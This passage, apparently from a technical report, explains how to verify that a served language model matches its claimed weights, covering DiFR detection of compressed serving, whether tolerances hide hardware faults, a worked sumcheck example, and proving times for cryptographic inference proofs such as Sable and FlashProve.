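More than 98% of tokens matched when the operator ran the model honestly. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit compression almost perfectly from 300 tokens, about the length of one answer. If the operator compressed only the stored attention data (the KV cache) to 8 bits, detection typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed copies of the model's internal numbers, much as TOPLOC does. It detected 4-bit compression from two tokens and used 25–75% less data than earlier methods.

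Seeds are unnecessary if the server always picks the most likely token. Anyone who has an open model's weights can therefore check a service by requesting answers in that mode, but a dishonest operator could serve the genuine model only for those requests.

All these methods need the weights, so ordinary users of a closed model can't use them. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that those users also lack the seed and any hidden instructions. The company has all three, and an auditor it trusts could have them too.

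### Would the tolerance hide a faulty chip?

A tolerance for rounding will also hide some hardware errors. TOPLOC's limit of 10 steps allows the largest numbers in the layer to be off by about 4–8% on average, and 38 exponents may also be wrong. One of ByteDance's defective GPUs made errors that averaged less than 0.001. Errors that small would almost certainly pass the check, but a flip in a top exponent bit would probably fail it.

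An isolated error smaller than ordinary rounding poses little threat to a model's behaviour, because healthy machines make errors of that size all the time. A damaged weight is more worrying because its effect is consistent, while rounding errors tend to cancel. Nobody appears to have tried TOPLOC or DiFR on a model with a hardware fault, so it is unclear whether the damaged agent from the earlier experiment would have passed either test.

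An average can miss errors that are large but rare. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a software bug that, for 1% of tokens, chose at random between the two most likely candidates. For one model, the average gap did not reveal the bug when the checker accepted several types of hardware as honest. Giving more weight to rare large gaps made it detectable, and matching the checker's hardware and software to the server's also helped. A defective chip might corrupt far fewer than 1% of tokens, so an operator looking for hardware faults should examine the largest gaps as well as the average.

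The operator may not need any tolerance, because ordinary serving software can return identical bits under the same conditions. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* found that this held even for two cards of the same GPU type rented from different cloud providers. Only the batch size changed while the server was running, so the server has to record just one extra integer per step. The main exceptions were some integer-compressed models whose kernels added numbers in an unpredictable order.

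The same paper describes an emulator that runs on an ordinary CPU and reproduces the results of several NVIDIA GPUs bit for bit, including a full pass through a model with about 4 billion weights. This could help detect faults that all GPUs of one type share, because the check would run on a CPU instead. But the emulator takes some functions from tables that the researchers recorded on real GPUs, so it would also reproduce any mistakes in those tables.

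With an exact comparison, the main limit on detection is how many responses the operator rechecks. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a replica corrupts one response in 1,000 and the operator rechecks a random 1%. The replica would have to produce about 300 corrupted responses before the operator had a 95% chance of catching at least one. That would take about 300,000 responses, of which the operator would recheck about 3,000. If the comparison had a tolerance that let half of the corrupted responses through, it would take about 600,000 responses. With an exact comparison but only one faulty replica in 100, the service as a whole would answer about 30 million requests before the operator had the same chance.

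### How a cryptographic proof works

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a way to check a response without access to the weights. The company publishes a commitment, a short value like a hash that is tied to specific weights but doesn't necessarily reveal them. It then attaches to each response a proof that the committed model produced it.

The proof turns the model's computation into a very large set of equations between whole numbers. Checking each one would take as long as running the model, so the verifier uses randomness to check them all at once. A common technique, sumcheck, lets a prover convince a verifier that a long list of numbers adds up to a certain total.

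For example, the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 add up to 10. The formula *f*(*x*, *y*) = 1 + 2*x* + *y* gives these four values when *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. The prover adds the formula's values at *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 and sends the result, 3 + 4*x*. The verifier checks that the values of this result at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, 3 and 7, add up to 10. It then picks a random *x*, say 5, and the prover has to show that *f*(5, 0) and *f*(5, 1) add up to 3 + 4 × 5 = 23. The prover sends *f*(5, *y*) = 11 + *y*, and the verifier checks that its values at *y* = 0 and *y* = 1, 11 and 12, add up to 23. Finally, the verifier picks a random *y*, say 7, and checks the single value *f*(5, 7) = 18 against the committed numbers.

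A prover who falsely claimed a total of 11 would have to send a different formula in the first step, such as 4 + 3*x*. That formula matches the true one only at *x* = 1, so a random *x* from a huge range will almost certainly expose the lie. Each round halves the list, so a list of a billion numbers takes about 30 rounds.

In practice, the prover derives the random choices by hashing everything it has already committed to, so nobody has to send them and the prover can't choose its numbers to suit them. The arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number, like hours on a clock, and the designer has to keep every value below that limit. Otherwise a prover could substitute a wrong number that looks the same after wrapping.

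### Proving times in 2026

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves inference for Qwen2.5-32B, a model with about 32 billion weights, on a single GPU. A 4,096-token sequence takes 92.5 seconds and a 16,384-token sequence takes 398 seconds. Across the three models tested, proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as inference, and verification takes 19 to 56 seconds on one CPU core.

Anthropic's FlashProve handles a much larger model. According to Solberg, it proves about 111 tokens per second on one GPU for Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 401 billion weights but uses only 16 billion of them for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. But by default, each proof checks only one token, the most likely continuation of up to 1,024 tokens of text.

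| System | Model | Proving time | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | Whole-number version, weights hidden |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | Whole-number version, weights not hidden |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds for one inference | Whole-number version, weights hidden |
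| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | 450 seconds for a test proof | Random samples of ordinary inference |

The zkLLM figure comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which timed the 2024 system for comparison. Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per weight and token. Other recent systems remain small in scale. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a model's computation layer by layer with proofs of under 4 kilobytes, but its tests used layers at most 768 numbers wide, compared with 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B.

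### What a proof reveals about a hardware fault

If the proof covers the exact function the server is supposed to run, checking it will catch any chip error that changes the answer. A prover that is working correctly can't produce a valid proof of a wrong answer, and an error during the proving would almost certainly make the proof invalid. The verifier doesn't have to allow for rounding or, unlike with attestation, trust the chip's maker. But the proof covers only the committed weights, so if a fault damaged them before the commitment, the proof will confirm that the server used the damaged weights.

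The exact function also differs from the model that companies normally serve. To avoid rounding differences, Sable and FlashProve replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. In Sable, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token as the 16-bit model at 86.3% of positions. The whole-number versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and maths, which don't measure safety. As with any converted model, the developer should run its safety evaluation on the version it serves.

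Song's FlashProve-Next instead leaves the normal serving software unchanged. It records the computation, picks a few hundred pieces at random and proves that each result is within a rounding tolerance. It checks each piece against its own recorded inputs, so rounding errors don't accumulate and the tolerance can be tighter than TOPLOC's. The system is designed to catch dishonest companies, and its default guarantee covers only cases in which the wrong pieces account for at least half of the computing work. A defective chip would normally corrupt far less than that, so a few hundred random checks would probably miss the errors.

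*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also proposes checking only part of the computation. The server commits to all its intermediate values and reveals only those along a path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and verification takes 12.44, but the check would miss an error outside the path.

An operator could also save computing by proving only some responses in full. With Sable, proving a random 1% would add 41–50% to the total computing, whereas recomputing the same 1% would add about 1%. Recomputing is much better if the operator only wants to find its own defective chips. The extra computing for proofs is easier to justify when someone outside the company needs evidence but can't have the weights.
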